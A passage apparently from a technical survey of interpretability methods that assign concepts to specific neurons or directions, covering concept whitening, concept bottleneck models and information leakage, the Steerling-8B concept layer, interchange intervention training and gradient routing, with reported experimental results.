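L_CAV measures how badly each direction fits its own concept. The rows of C are the directions, and entry (i, j) of CCᵀ is the cosine similarity between directions i and j, so the second term penalises every pair that isn't perpendicular.

In the two-neuron layer of lamps and beds, the starting directions are (1, 0.8) for lamps and (0.8, 1) for beds. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although each concept has its own neuron. The nearest perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the original neurons. The mixing in the whitened layer here comes from requiring the readings to be uncorrelated, and requiring only perpendicular directions would avoid it. The example favours this weaker requirement because the layer already stored the two concepts in perpendicular directions and at equal strength.

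On 40 facial attributes, the directions became nearly perpendicular after 300 rounds of optimisation, and the average AUC fell only slightly. The change varied by attribute, with "pale skin" becoming easier to detect, "young" becoming harder, and "black hair" hardly changing. Values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave both perpendicular directions and a good AUC, while much larger values produced perpendicular directions that no longer matched their concepts.

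Image edits provide more useful evidence. When Erogullari and colleagues added the original "necktie" direction to an image generator's activations, the faces gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties. Adding the perpendicular direction also produced a necktie but changed the rest of the face much less.

In a second test, they stamped a time on 40% of the training pictures of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use the stamp as a shortcut. They added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the unstamped ones. Removing the original "timestamp" direction from the activations helped slightly on pictures that all had a stamp but made the classifier much worse on clean pictures, because the edit also removed related concepts. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the classifier did well on both.

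These edits test purity but not exclusivity, and nothing in the network's training encouraged it to keep a concept within that concept's direction. Erogullari and colleagues suggest adding their penalty when training the network itself, which would bring the method closer to a constraint on neurons.

Two concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "aeroplane", could point in opposite directions instead, but Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) point out in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept* that this stops being possible as the number of concepts grows. If n directions all form the same angle with one another, the cosine of that angle cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). The widest possible angle is 180 degrees for two directions, 120 for three, 96 for ten and 90.6 for a hundred. With many such concepts, perpendicular axes are therefore close to the best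 available.

### The limits listed in 2021 and later work

Rudin and colleagues listed several obstacles to extending the method from a few concepts to a whole network. Later work has addressed them unevenly.

Concept whitening gives no reason for any of the 505 axes without an assigned concept to be interpretable, because rotating them among themselves changes neither the whiteness of the layer nor the alignment objective. Rudin and colleagues suggested that an unsupervised method might find candidate concepts for a person to check.

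The method of Doumanoglou and colleagues searches a layer of a trained network for perpendicular directions, each with a threshold, such that only a few directions exceed their thresholds at any position in a picture. It assumes that a patch showing part of a car doesn't also show an aeroplane or the sky. The resulting directions were more interpretable than the neurons of several standard networks, according to extended versions of the network dissection measures. A person still has to name the directions, and because the search happens after training, it doesn't prevent the network from spreading a concept over many of them.

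Loading the data is a more practical limit. In the published algorithm, each update of Q uses one batch of examples per concept for every 20 batches of task images. Seven concepts add about a third to the number of images, but 500 concepts would require 25 concept images for every task image. Rudin and colleagues proposed using a random subset of the concepts at each update, which no one had tried by 2021. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) aligned 21 concepts, three times as many as in the main 2020 experiments.

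Besides aligning axes with concepts, that paper requires the latent space to preserve the relation between parent and child concepts, such as a general category and its members. The six types of lamp show why this matters, since any axis that responds to a type of lamp also indicates that a lamp is present. Rudin and colleagues were worried about a different hierarchy, in which early layers compute colours and textures and deeper layers compute objects. Someone therefore has to decide which concepts belong in which layer, and keeping 21 related concepts together in one latent space doesn't settle that choice.

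Chen and colleagues whitened one layer at a time and trained a separate network for each position of the module. In *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023) whitened several layers of a graph neural network, using known molecular properties as the concepts. Such a network represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and updates each atom's activations from those of its neighbours. An axis has one activation per atom instead of a grid, so Proietti and colleagues introduced two new ways to summarise it, based on selecting the atoms that matter most. They measured each concept's importance in each whitened layer and report that whitening the extra layers improved both classification and interpretability.

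These networks usually have only a few layers, so the task is easier than in a deep image network. Aligning each layer separately leaves the connections between layers unconstrained. Information about a property could move off its axis after one whitened layer and back onto it at the next.

Other papers have applied the method to new fields without removing its limits. These include *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) and *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025), which is about a family of crystals. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) combines whitening with concept alignment to try to make a model's answers safer.

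The hardest limit to remove is that someone must choose and label the concepts before the method can align them. Chen and colleagues had to choose concepts for the skin-lesion collection, a set of 9,058 images from which the network predicted malignancy. They used patient age and lesion size to define two yes-or-no concepts, "under 20 years old" and "at least 10 mm across". Average accuracy over the two classes was 72.3% with the module and 71.7% without it.

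Shuffling the age axis barely changed the predictions. The size axis mattered more than about three-quarters of the 512 axes. Axis 76, which had not been assigned a concept, mattered most. In the ten pictures that activated it most, the regions responsible tended to lie on the border of the lesion, and doctors regard an irregular border as a stronger warning sign of melanoma than size. Chen and colleagues proposed asking a physician to label irregular borders so that the concept could have its own axis. Ten pictures are weak evidence of what an axis represents, and even if axis 76 does represent irregular borders, it may not hold everything the layer has computed about borders.

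## Concept bottlenecks and the extra information in concept neurons

Concept whitening leaves most of a layer's axes without an assigned concept, and later layers can use any information in those axes. A concept bottleneck model has no unassigned axes. Its first part predicts a list of labelled concepts from the photograph, and its second part predicts the answer from that list alone. Neural networks trained directly from input to answer replaced versions of this design from around 2009 because they were more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that a deep network could use the design and remain competitive.

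To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer so that it has exactly one neuron per concept, and add a loss that ties each neuron to its concept's labels. If g is the part before the bottleneck and f the part after it, the model computes:

ĉ = g(x)
ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is the list of concept scores, and ŷ is the predicted answer. A bedroom classifier with neurons for lamps, beds and curtains would have to base its label on three numbers. A person could read all three, or change one and see whether the label changes.

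### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and first meets g's scores at test time. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, so it can adapt to g's mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising:

Loss(answer) + λ Σⱼ Loss(concept j)

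In joint training, g's concept scores can shift to improve the answer, and λ sets the penalty for departing from the concept labels. As λ approaches zero, those labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network.

They tested the schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 data points and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black.

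| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade. The sequential model matched the ordinary network while using about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the other two schemes lost. It got individual attributes wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the other schemes, so these error rates are no evidence that its concept scores contained extra information.

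### Correcting a concept by hand

A user who sees that the model has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur can correct the bone spur score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten were correct, because its f was trained on true concept values.

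Corrections also improved accuracy on the birds, though it took several to make a large difference. These results are optimistic because the simulated user never made a mistake and the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes.

With λ set to 0.01 on the X-rays, correcting the concepts of a joint model slightly increased its error. The scores had diverged from the labels, so replacing a score with the true value gave f a number that didn't fit how it had learned to use the scores.

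In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, and the independent model's was 48.2%. Using concepts helped somewhat, because birds on many backgrounds share an attribute such as black wings, but the independent model's error rate was still twice its rate on the original photographs.

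### Why one route doesn't keep concepts apart

The answer can depend only on information that passes through the concept neurons, but information about lamps may still pass through the bed neuron. The concept loss trains the lamp neuron to predict lamps, which encourages sufficiency. It doesn't penalise the bed neuron for carrying lamp information (leakage) or the lamp neuron for carrying other information, such as the colour of the walls (impurity). Papers on concept bottlenecks call both "information leakage".

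Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated both with artificial data. They drew three independent numbers for each example and defined three concepts, each being whether one of the numbers was positive. The task was to say whether at least two were positive. In a jointly trained model, each neuron predicted its own concept with an AUC above 0.999. But each also predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, when it should have been 0.5 because the concepts are independent. Exclusivity and purity therefore both fail, although equation (5) very nearly holds, since the other neurons can add little information to one that is almost always right.

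They then removed the third concept and its neuron. Someone who knows only whether the first two numbers are positive can answer with certainty when the signs match but has to guess when they differ, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The model with two neurons reached 0.999 because each neuron also carried information about the third concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75. When the signs differ, a person who read the two neurons as plain concepts would often be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

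Margeloiu and co-authors had reported extra information in concept scores earlier in 2021. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, Margeloiu's group attributed this to joint training, which rewards g for putting anything useful for the answer into the scores, and recommended training g without reference to the task.

### Scores for "4" and "5" that help identify odd numbers

Mahinpei and colleagues found that this precaution isn't enough. They trained g to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data. With g fixed, they trained f to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true labels were "no" for every image, so they carried no information. A model restricted to them would be right 50% of the time, but f reached 69% accuracy using the scores.

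The scores could do this because they vary continuously. If one image looks slightly more like a 4 than another, the two get slightly different scores, even if both scores indicate "no". The score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

This test is somewhat artificial, because g's training images included no 4s or 5s, so it could not have learned to recognise either. A second experiment avoids this problem. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of possible images with random planes and labelled each image by which side of each plane it fell on. These concepts mean nothing to a person, but they have both positive and negative examples. The images were of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to predict parity.

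| Random concepts | Accuracy from true labels | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that took the pixels directly as input was 99% accurate. The impurity is the additional accuracy in the last column, which grew from 3 to 14 percentage points. The rise in the middle column doesn't count as impurity, because the labels themselves predict parity. High accuracy isn't evidence that the chosen concepts matter for the task, since 100 meaningless concepts gave nearly the same accuracy as the pixels.

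The amount of impurity also depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In a third experiment, true labels gave 74.5% accuracy and soft scores gave 95.9%. Passing the soft scores through a sigmoid, which squeezes them between 0 and 1, reduced accuracy to 89.5%.

### Measuring the extra information

For the whole bottleneck, the impurity that matters to the task is:

I(y; ĉ | c)

This is the information that the scores provide about the answer y once the true concepts c are known. For individual neurons, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage by comparing the score with its label:

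I(ĉⱼ; y) > I(cⱼ; y)
I(ĉⱼ; cₖ) > I(cⱼ; cₖ)

The lamp neuron carries more information than the lamp label does, about the answer in the first case and about beds in the second.

In the parity test, the true labels never vary, so the whole-layer measure is the information the two scores carry about parity. For a balanced yes-or-no question, 69% accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information.

The measures can disagree. Applying the chain rule to one neuron gives:

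I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y) = I(ĉⱼ; y | cⱼ) − I(cⱼ; y | ĉⱼ)

The first term on the right is the extra information in the neuron, and the second is the information about its concept that the neuron fails to capture. If a lamp neuron gains 0.2 bits from wall colour and loses 0.2 bits by missing lamps, the left side is zero and the comparison shows no impurity. The whole-layer measure takes every true concept as known, so it misses a different kind of impurity, such as lamp information in the bed neuron.

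Both also ignore information that is irrelevant to the answer. Almudévar and colleagues therefore left some known image properties out of the concept list. For each one, they estimated how much the scores reduced the uncertainty that remained once the true concepts were known. On Shapes3D, a collection of rendered scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, which does not depend on the scene's orientation. A bottleneck model's scores still removed 20.6% of the remaining uncertainty about orientation, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary network's representation.

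### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts, which give the second part of the model only a yes or no for each concept. A lamp neuron then can't pass on wall colour through small differences in its score, but the model also loses any information the concept list omits. Almudévar and colleagues tested an extension of this design that also models how concepts depend on one another. On images of a robot arm, using concepts that gave little information about the object the arm was holding, it identified the object's shape in 24.2% of images, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary bottleneck. On images of birds, its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 77.6%. Its scores before rounding were as impure as the ordinary bottleneck's, so anyone who reads those scores instead of the rounded values has the same difficulty.

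A side channel adds neurons with no assigned concept, meant to carry the missing information. Koh and colleagues warned that a user could no longer cleanly edit one concept, because the side channel might carry it too. Mahinpei and colleagues added one unassigned neuron to their model with two of the three concepts. The neuron didn't reliably learn the missing concept; its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. The two assigned neurons still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of nearly 0.7.

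Orthogonality losses penalise overlap between parts of the layer, such as the named concepts and a side channel. They usually remove correlations, which are only one form of dependence. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this limitation on concept whitening, using a network that decided whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned two axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2". The axes passed the checks that Chen and colleagues proposed, yet any axis, aligned or not, could be used to predict "1", "2" and "3". Those checks reduce the grid of activations on each axis to a single number, but later layers receive the whole grid.

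Decision trees can locate impurity in concept scores without removing it. A researcher can grow a tree on hard concepts and then add splits on the soft scores. If a new split improves the predictions for some group of images, the scores contain extra information about that group. Ragkousis and Parbhoo proposed a method of this kind in 2024. It suits cases where a person can read the whole tree, which becomes difficult with hundreds of concepts.

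Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty for impurity during training. Each neuron has a target value of +3 when its concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Training adds random noise with a variance of 1 to the neuron's activation zⱼ and, up to a constant factor, penalises:

γ (zⱼ − targetⱼ)²

A larger γ pulls the neuron's value towards +3 for all lamp photographs and towards −3 for all others. Differences caused by brightness or wall colour then shrink until they are too small to distinguish from the noise. The penalty is a tractable form of I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), which must be zero for strict purity.

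The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one that uses the strongest penalty tested. "Extra information" is the fraction by which the scores reduce uncertainty about withheld properties relevant to the task.

| Data | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalty | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
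| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Birds | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Animals | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The penalty worked completely on the artificial images but only partly on photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 points for a very small gain in purity. A milder penalty sometimes gave a better trade-off. On Shapes3D, it reduced the extra information to 2.5% with no loss of accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is not a defect, because it means the model has stopped relying on information outside its concepts. Their argument is reasonable for someone who wants decisions based only on those concepts, but few people would use a classifier that is wrong three times out of four.

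The penalty also helps enforce the disentanglement constraint. If every neuron in the bottleneck is pure, the bed neuron depends on the photograph only through whether there is a bed, so it can reveal information about lamps only to the extent that the presence of a bed does. In a layer made entirely of concept neurons, enforcing purity therefore prevents any leakage beyond what correlations between concepts produce. This doesn't work in a layer with a side channel, because purity is defined relative to a neuron's assigned concept and the side channel's neurons have none.

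### The case for keeping the extra information

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on the oracle impurity score, now argues that trying to eliminate all extra information is a mistake. His argument starts from an assumption behind the strict design, that the input adds nothing about the answer once the concepts are known:

I(y; x | c) ≈ 0

Real concept lists rarely meet this condition. Labels are expensive, and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Methods that generate concepts automatically still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are incomplete too. If the list omits something the answer depends on, a model whose neurons carry only the listed concepts can't be fully accurate. The question is whether a model can get the missing information without making the concepts unusable.

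His answer is "benign leakage", for which he gives two conditions. He divides each concept's representation into a part c̄ⱼ that changes when a user edits the concept, and a remainder Rⱼ. With R as all the remainders together, the conditions are:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)
I(y; c̄ⱼ | Rⱼ, ĉ₋ⱼ) ≈ I(y; cⱼ | c₋ⱼ)

The subscript −j means every concept except j. The first condition requires the remainders to supply what the concept list omits. The second requires the editable part to contribute as much to the answer as the true concept would. This rules out an important case of leakage, in which the remainder holds a perfect copy of the lamp concept. The editable part would then add nothing, and the left side would be zero.

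The second condition is hard to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga instead adds a loss that penalises the model's errors on the answer when the true values replace all the concept scores. He hypothesises that networks then tend to satisfy the second condition as well, because using the value already supplied is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

He tested it on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which allows little extra information, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 additional unassigned neurons identified 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937. Correcting concepts improved the hybrid, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts correct. Without the added loss, corrections didn't help a hybrid of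 this size.

He also compared the two models' weights. For each species, he listed the five neurons with the largest weights. On average, the lists from the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 neurons, about the same as the 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starts. For a hybrid without the added loss, the overlap was 2.01.

These results are strong evidence that extra information does not necessarily prevent useful corrections, but weaker evidence that the hybrid's reasoning is as readable as the independent model's. Even if each of the 500 unassigned neurons has a small weight, their combined effect could be large, and a list of the top five would miss it. The accuracy gap of 26 percentage points suggests that the combined effect is large.

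The corrections don't rule out leakage either. During training, the added loss gives f the true concept, which is more reliable than any copy the network could infer from the photograph. The model can therefore learn to follow corrections even if its unassigned neurons also contain the concept. To check equation (5) or exclusivity, a researcher would have to probe those 500 neurons for each concept or swap them between photographs.

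Espinosa Zarlenga responds to the concern about readability by arguing that even a partial explanation is useful. When the concept list is incomplete, a strict bottleneck explains no more of the task than the hybrid does and is much less accurate. He accepts that extra information may let a model exploit accidental patterns in its training data, but treats this as a problem for all deep networks. His case is strongest for incomplete lists like the one with 22 bird attributes. On the knee X-rays, where the list was nearly complete, the independent model was already as accurate as the ordinary network and gained most from a full set of corrections.

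### From concepts to the answer

Even pure concepts are of limited use if people can't follow how the model combines them. The simplest choice for f is a linear map, a weighted sum of the concept scores. Koh and colleagues used one for the birds, so a person can list how much each attribute contributed to the prediction of a species. For the knees, they used a small three-layer network, which is harder to interpret.

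When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a linear map, the model was about as accurate as before, but correcting concepts helped less. They could not explain the smaller benefit, which occurred even with independent training, where the change did not affect the concept predictions.

One possible reason is that a linear map can't represent how the concepts interact. Suppose a knee has grade 1 if it shows either of two signs, a and b, or both, and grade 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit is:

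grade = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b

It predicts 0.25 with no signs, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, so it is always wrong by 0.25, even with correct concept scores. Noisy concept scores cause other errors that may make this one hard to notice, but it is the only error left once a user corrects the concepts.

Joint training can hide the weakness by making the scores impure. If g lowers both scores to 0.75 whenever both signs are present, the linear map gives exactly 1, but the score for each sign now depends on the other sign. A user who corrects both scores to 1 makes the prediction worse, raising it to 1.25. A map that is too simple may therefore lead to impure scores, so a designer who wants readable weights has to check that the task is close to linear in the concepts.

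Impurity makes the weights misleading. In Mahinpei and colleagues' example with three numbers, all three concepts matter equally, but the weights learned from impure scores made the first concept seem more important than the others.

### Language models with a concept layer

A language model predicts text on any subject, so no concept list can be complete for it. Sun and co-authors built concept bottleneck large language models for both classifying and generating text. Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, applies the idea to general text with a much larger list. A concept module between the body of the model and its output layer splits the hidden state h into three parts:

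h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, combines about 33,000 labelled concepts, each with a score and a direction in the latent space. The second, u, combines about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

The residual in this "additive concept bottleneck" is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to the original hidden state. The output layer therefore receives everything it would have received without the module, which means the module doesn't force information through the concepts, despite its name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the Guide Labs team's technical report on the model, describes how training keeps the residual small. The developers randomly drop parts of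 the residual and train the discovered concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out.

According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. The later technical report gives 87.6%. The residual path therefore supplies roughly 12% to 16%, although Guide Labs describes it in the software's documentation as a "small correction term". The technical report defines the concept module's share as:

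(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

Here w holds the output weights for a token. The top line adds the labelled and discovered concepts together, so these percentages are an upper limit on the share that passes through concepts named before training. The formula also doesn't account for contributions that cancel. If the labelled concepts contribute +5 to a word's score, the discovered ones −4 and the residual +1, the concept module's share is 90%, but the residual supplies half of the word's total score of 2.

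Removing the residual is a better test because it measures the residual's effect on the output. The company reports that removing it made only a small difference on several standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that those tasks don't depend heavily on the residual, but they may still depend heavily on the discovered concepts.

The developers take two further steps against impurity and leakage. Early in training, they mostly use the true concept labels in place of the model's own scores, much as in independent training, and gradually use the labels less as the scores improve. They also penalise correlation between k and u. Correlation is a more appropriate measure here than in the middle of an image network, because the layer that takes the concepts as input is linear. The penalty doesn't cover the residual, which could still contain information about a labelled concept.

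The concept names are only partly reliable. Guide Labs built the concept list automatically from millions of documents and asked people to examine lists of words associated with a sample of the concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%. For the finished model, another language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

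Editing a concept can also affect unrelated words. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "Publisher" became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their output weights pointed the opposite way. They solved this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept promotes. Both this correction and the concept module act after the last transformer layer, so the transformer layers can spread a concept over any number of neurons.

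## Deciding during training where a concept is learned

Before training a network, researchers can also choose a region of it, such as a few neurons in each layer, and then control what that region learns. They do this by training on swapped activations or by limiting which weights each training example can change. Much of this work aims to remove dangerous knowledge from language models, so the region often holds a whole subject, such as biology, instead of a single concept like "lamp".

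### Training on swapped activations

Swapping activations between two inputs is usually a way to measure what a finished network uses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned it into a training method called interchange intervention training. The researcher writes a causal model, a short program that states how the answer should depend on the concepts, and assigns neurons to each concept. Training then takes two inputs, a base b and a source s. It runs the network on the base, but gives the designated neurons n the values they have for the source. The target is the causal model's answer for the base when the concept c takes its value from the source:

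minimise Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss(network on b with n = n(s), causal model on b with c = c(s))

Their worked example is a tiny network that computes "and". Let its inputs be lamp and bed, each 0 or 1, so that it should answer yes only when a room has both:

n₁ = 0.45·lamp + 0.05·bed
n₂ = 0.05·lamp + 0.5·bed
output = n₁ + n₂ − 1

The network answers yes if the output is positive. The output is 0.05 with both objects, −0.5 with only a lamp, −0.45 with only a bed and −1 with neither, so every answer is right.

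Now let n₁ be the lamp neuron and n₂ the bed neuron. The base is a room with only a bed, and the source is a room with only a lamp. Swapping in the source's value for n₁ gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs no. The causal model takes the lamp from the source and the bed from the base, and outputs yes. Of the 32 possible swaps, six give a wrong answer, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%.

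Adding a lamp to a room raises the output by 0.5, but only 0.45 of that passes through the lamp neuron. The other 0.05 passes through the bed neuron, so equation (5) fails by 0.05 when signal is measured as causal effect on the output.

One training step on this swap raises the lamp weight in n₁ to 0.5012, the bed weight in n₂ to 0.5512 and the constant to −0.9488, and slightly increases the output's weights on both neurons. All 32 swaps then give the right answer, but only because the step gave the answers a larger margin for error. A lamp still leaks 0.05 into the output through the bed neuron. An interchange accuracy of 100% therefore shows that the signals match closely enough to give the right yes or no, but not that they are equal.

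Geiger and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, every swap gives the answer the causal model predicts. They do not expect to reach zero in practice.

This training objective is a causal version of signal-matching because changing the designated neuron alone must have the full effect of changing the concept. If later layers also read a copy of the lamp signal elsewhere, the copy keeps its old value during the swap and pulls the output away from the target, so training weakens the copy's influence. The objective also penalises some impurity, since swapping a lamp neuron that carried bed information would transfer the source's bed along with its lamp. It does not penalise information that later layers ignore, so an unused copy of the lamp signal can survive.

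Besides concept labels, the method needs someone to specify how the answer should change when only the concept changes. This is easy for "and" but hard for "bedroom", because nobody has a rule for how much a lamp should count towards calling a room a bedroom.

### Results with designated regions

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. They divided an early layer of ResNet18 into quarters, assigned each quarter to the digit in the matching part of the picture, and tested the network on digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

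| Training | Accuracy on test pictures | Interchange accuracy, training | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus a digit classifier on each quarter | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Swapped quarters of the pictures | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Swapped activations, same quarter only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swapped activations, any quarter | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

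The digit classifiers trained each quarter to identify its own digit, but interchange accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence for Rudin and colleagues' view that training a neuron to detect a concept doesn't guarantee that the network will use the concept through that neuron.

Swapping activations only within the same quarter gave almost perfect interchange accuracy on the training pictures but failed on the test pictures. A network can therefore meet the constraint on its training data and violate it elsewhere. The successful version also swapped activations between quarters, which trained the network to represent the same kind of thing in all four. Swapping parts of the pictures worked nearly as well without changing any activations directly, so this task is weak evidence that internal swaps are necessary.

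The researchers found stronger evidence in a language task. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and assigned an intermediate step of the reasoning to the activations above one word. When they trained it on new sentences made by recombining phrases, the model answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy. When they trained it on swapped activations, answer accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100% if the designated region was in layer 6 or later.

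Results were less complete on a task of following commands in a grid world. The size, colour and shape of the target object each had their own group of 25 activations. For unfamiliar combinations involving size, exact matches after swaps rose from 36% to 65%, and to 75% with added classifiers. For unfamiliar directions of travel, the best result was only 12%.

The designer can place a concept only in some parts of the network. In the digit task, each region had to lie directly above its own quarter of the picture, and regions near the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that results can depend on which part of the network each concept is assigned to.

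### Routing gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that needs no causal model. After each example, ordinary training works backwards from the loss to find its gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing blocks or rescales parts of this backward calculation, depending on the example. For a part v of the network, the routed gradient is:

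gradient at v = Σ over u of α(v, u) · (gradient at u) · (∂u/∂v)

The sum covers every later part u that takes v as a direct input. The researcher chooses the weights α for each example. Setting all of them to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection.

In practice, Cloud and colleagues apply a mask m to the activations a of a few layers:

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

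The stop-gradient function, stop, returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The two terms add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the network's output. In the backward calculation, only the first term passes the gradient back, multiplied by m. For a lamp photograph, a designer could set m to 1 for the lamp neuron and 0 for the other 499. The error on that photograph would then change how the earlier layers compute the lamp neuron, but would not pass back through the other neurons.

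In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and 5–9 to the bottom 16. To test the separation, they trained another decoder to reconstruct every digit from the bottom 16 numbers alone, without letting it influence how the pictures were encoded. Its average error per pixel was 0.08–0.09 for the digits 5–9 and 0.31–0.33 for 0–4. For 0–4, it produced nearly the same blur each time.

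The bottom half therefore carried little usable information about which of the digits 0–4 a picture showed or how it was written. It probably still indicated that the digit was one of those five, since the decoder's blurry outputs for them differed from its reconstructions of 5–9. A fair test of exclusivity has to allow for this, as with other correlated concepts.

### Why the rest of the network can still learn the concept

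This separation required penalties on the code as well as routing. When Cloud and colleagues removed the penalties, the bottom half no longer separated the digits. They also trained an ordinary autoencoder without penalties on only some of the digits, and its code was good enough to reconstruct the digits left out of training.

A mask controls which examples change a region's weights, but every example still passes through the region. A region that learns to encode the strokes of a 7 can also encode the strokes of a 4. A neuron that learns to detect bright patches from photographs of windows will also respond to lamps, even if no lamp photograph ever changed its weights. Later layers can then use that response to detect lamps.

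The decisive penalty was an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the code. The mask applied only to the reconstruction error, so the penalty acted on both halves of the code for every digit. For a picture of a 4, nothing rewarded activity in the bottom half, and the penalty pushed that activity towards zero. This probably explains why the combination worked. It also suggests that keeping a concept in only one part of a layer requires something that removes it from the rest, in addition to a rule about where the network may learn it.

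Even then, the visual difference between the two halves was less clear outside the settings Cloud and colleagues chose, though they could also divide the code into ten parts, one per digit. They call separating digits "unnatural" for an autoencoder because different digits share strokes. A high L1 penalty also separated the digits without any routing when they trained separate autoencoders on the two sets.

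### One channel for "California"

The experiment closest to one neuron per concept used a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word in the training text was "California", Cloud and colleagues let the gradient through only one channel of the residual stream in layers 6–18. After training, the word whose output weights pointed most strongly along that channel was "California", followed by other forms of the word and then by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona. Adding a single number to the channel made the model write about California.

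The channel clearly influences the output for its concept, but it also promotes other states, so it is impure if the concept is California alone. Neither the word list nor the steering shows what information about California the other channels carry.

Cloud and colleagues see the related words as an advantage. They call the effect absorption, which is unrelated to the fault of the same name in sparse autoencoders. Once the network has learned a useful feature in the region from routed examples, it can also use that feature for related, unrouted examples. This lowers the error on those examples, so they do less to train the same feature into the rest of the network. Absorption would help when labels are incomplete, since a mislabelled lamp photograph would mostly strengthen the existing lamp neuron.

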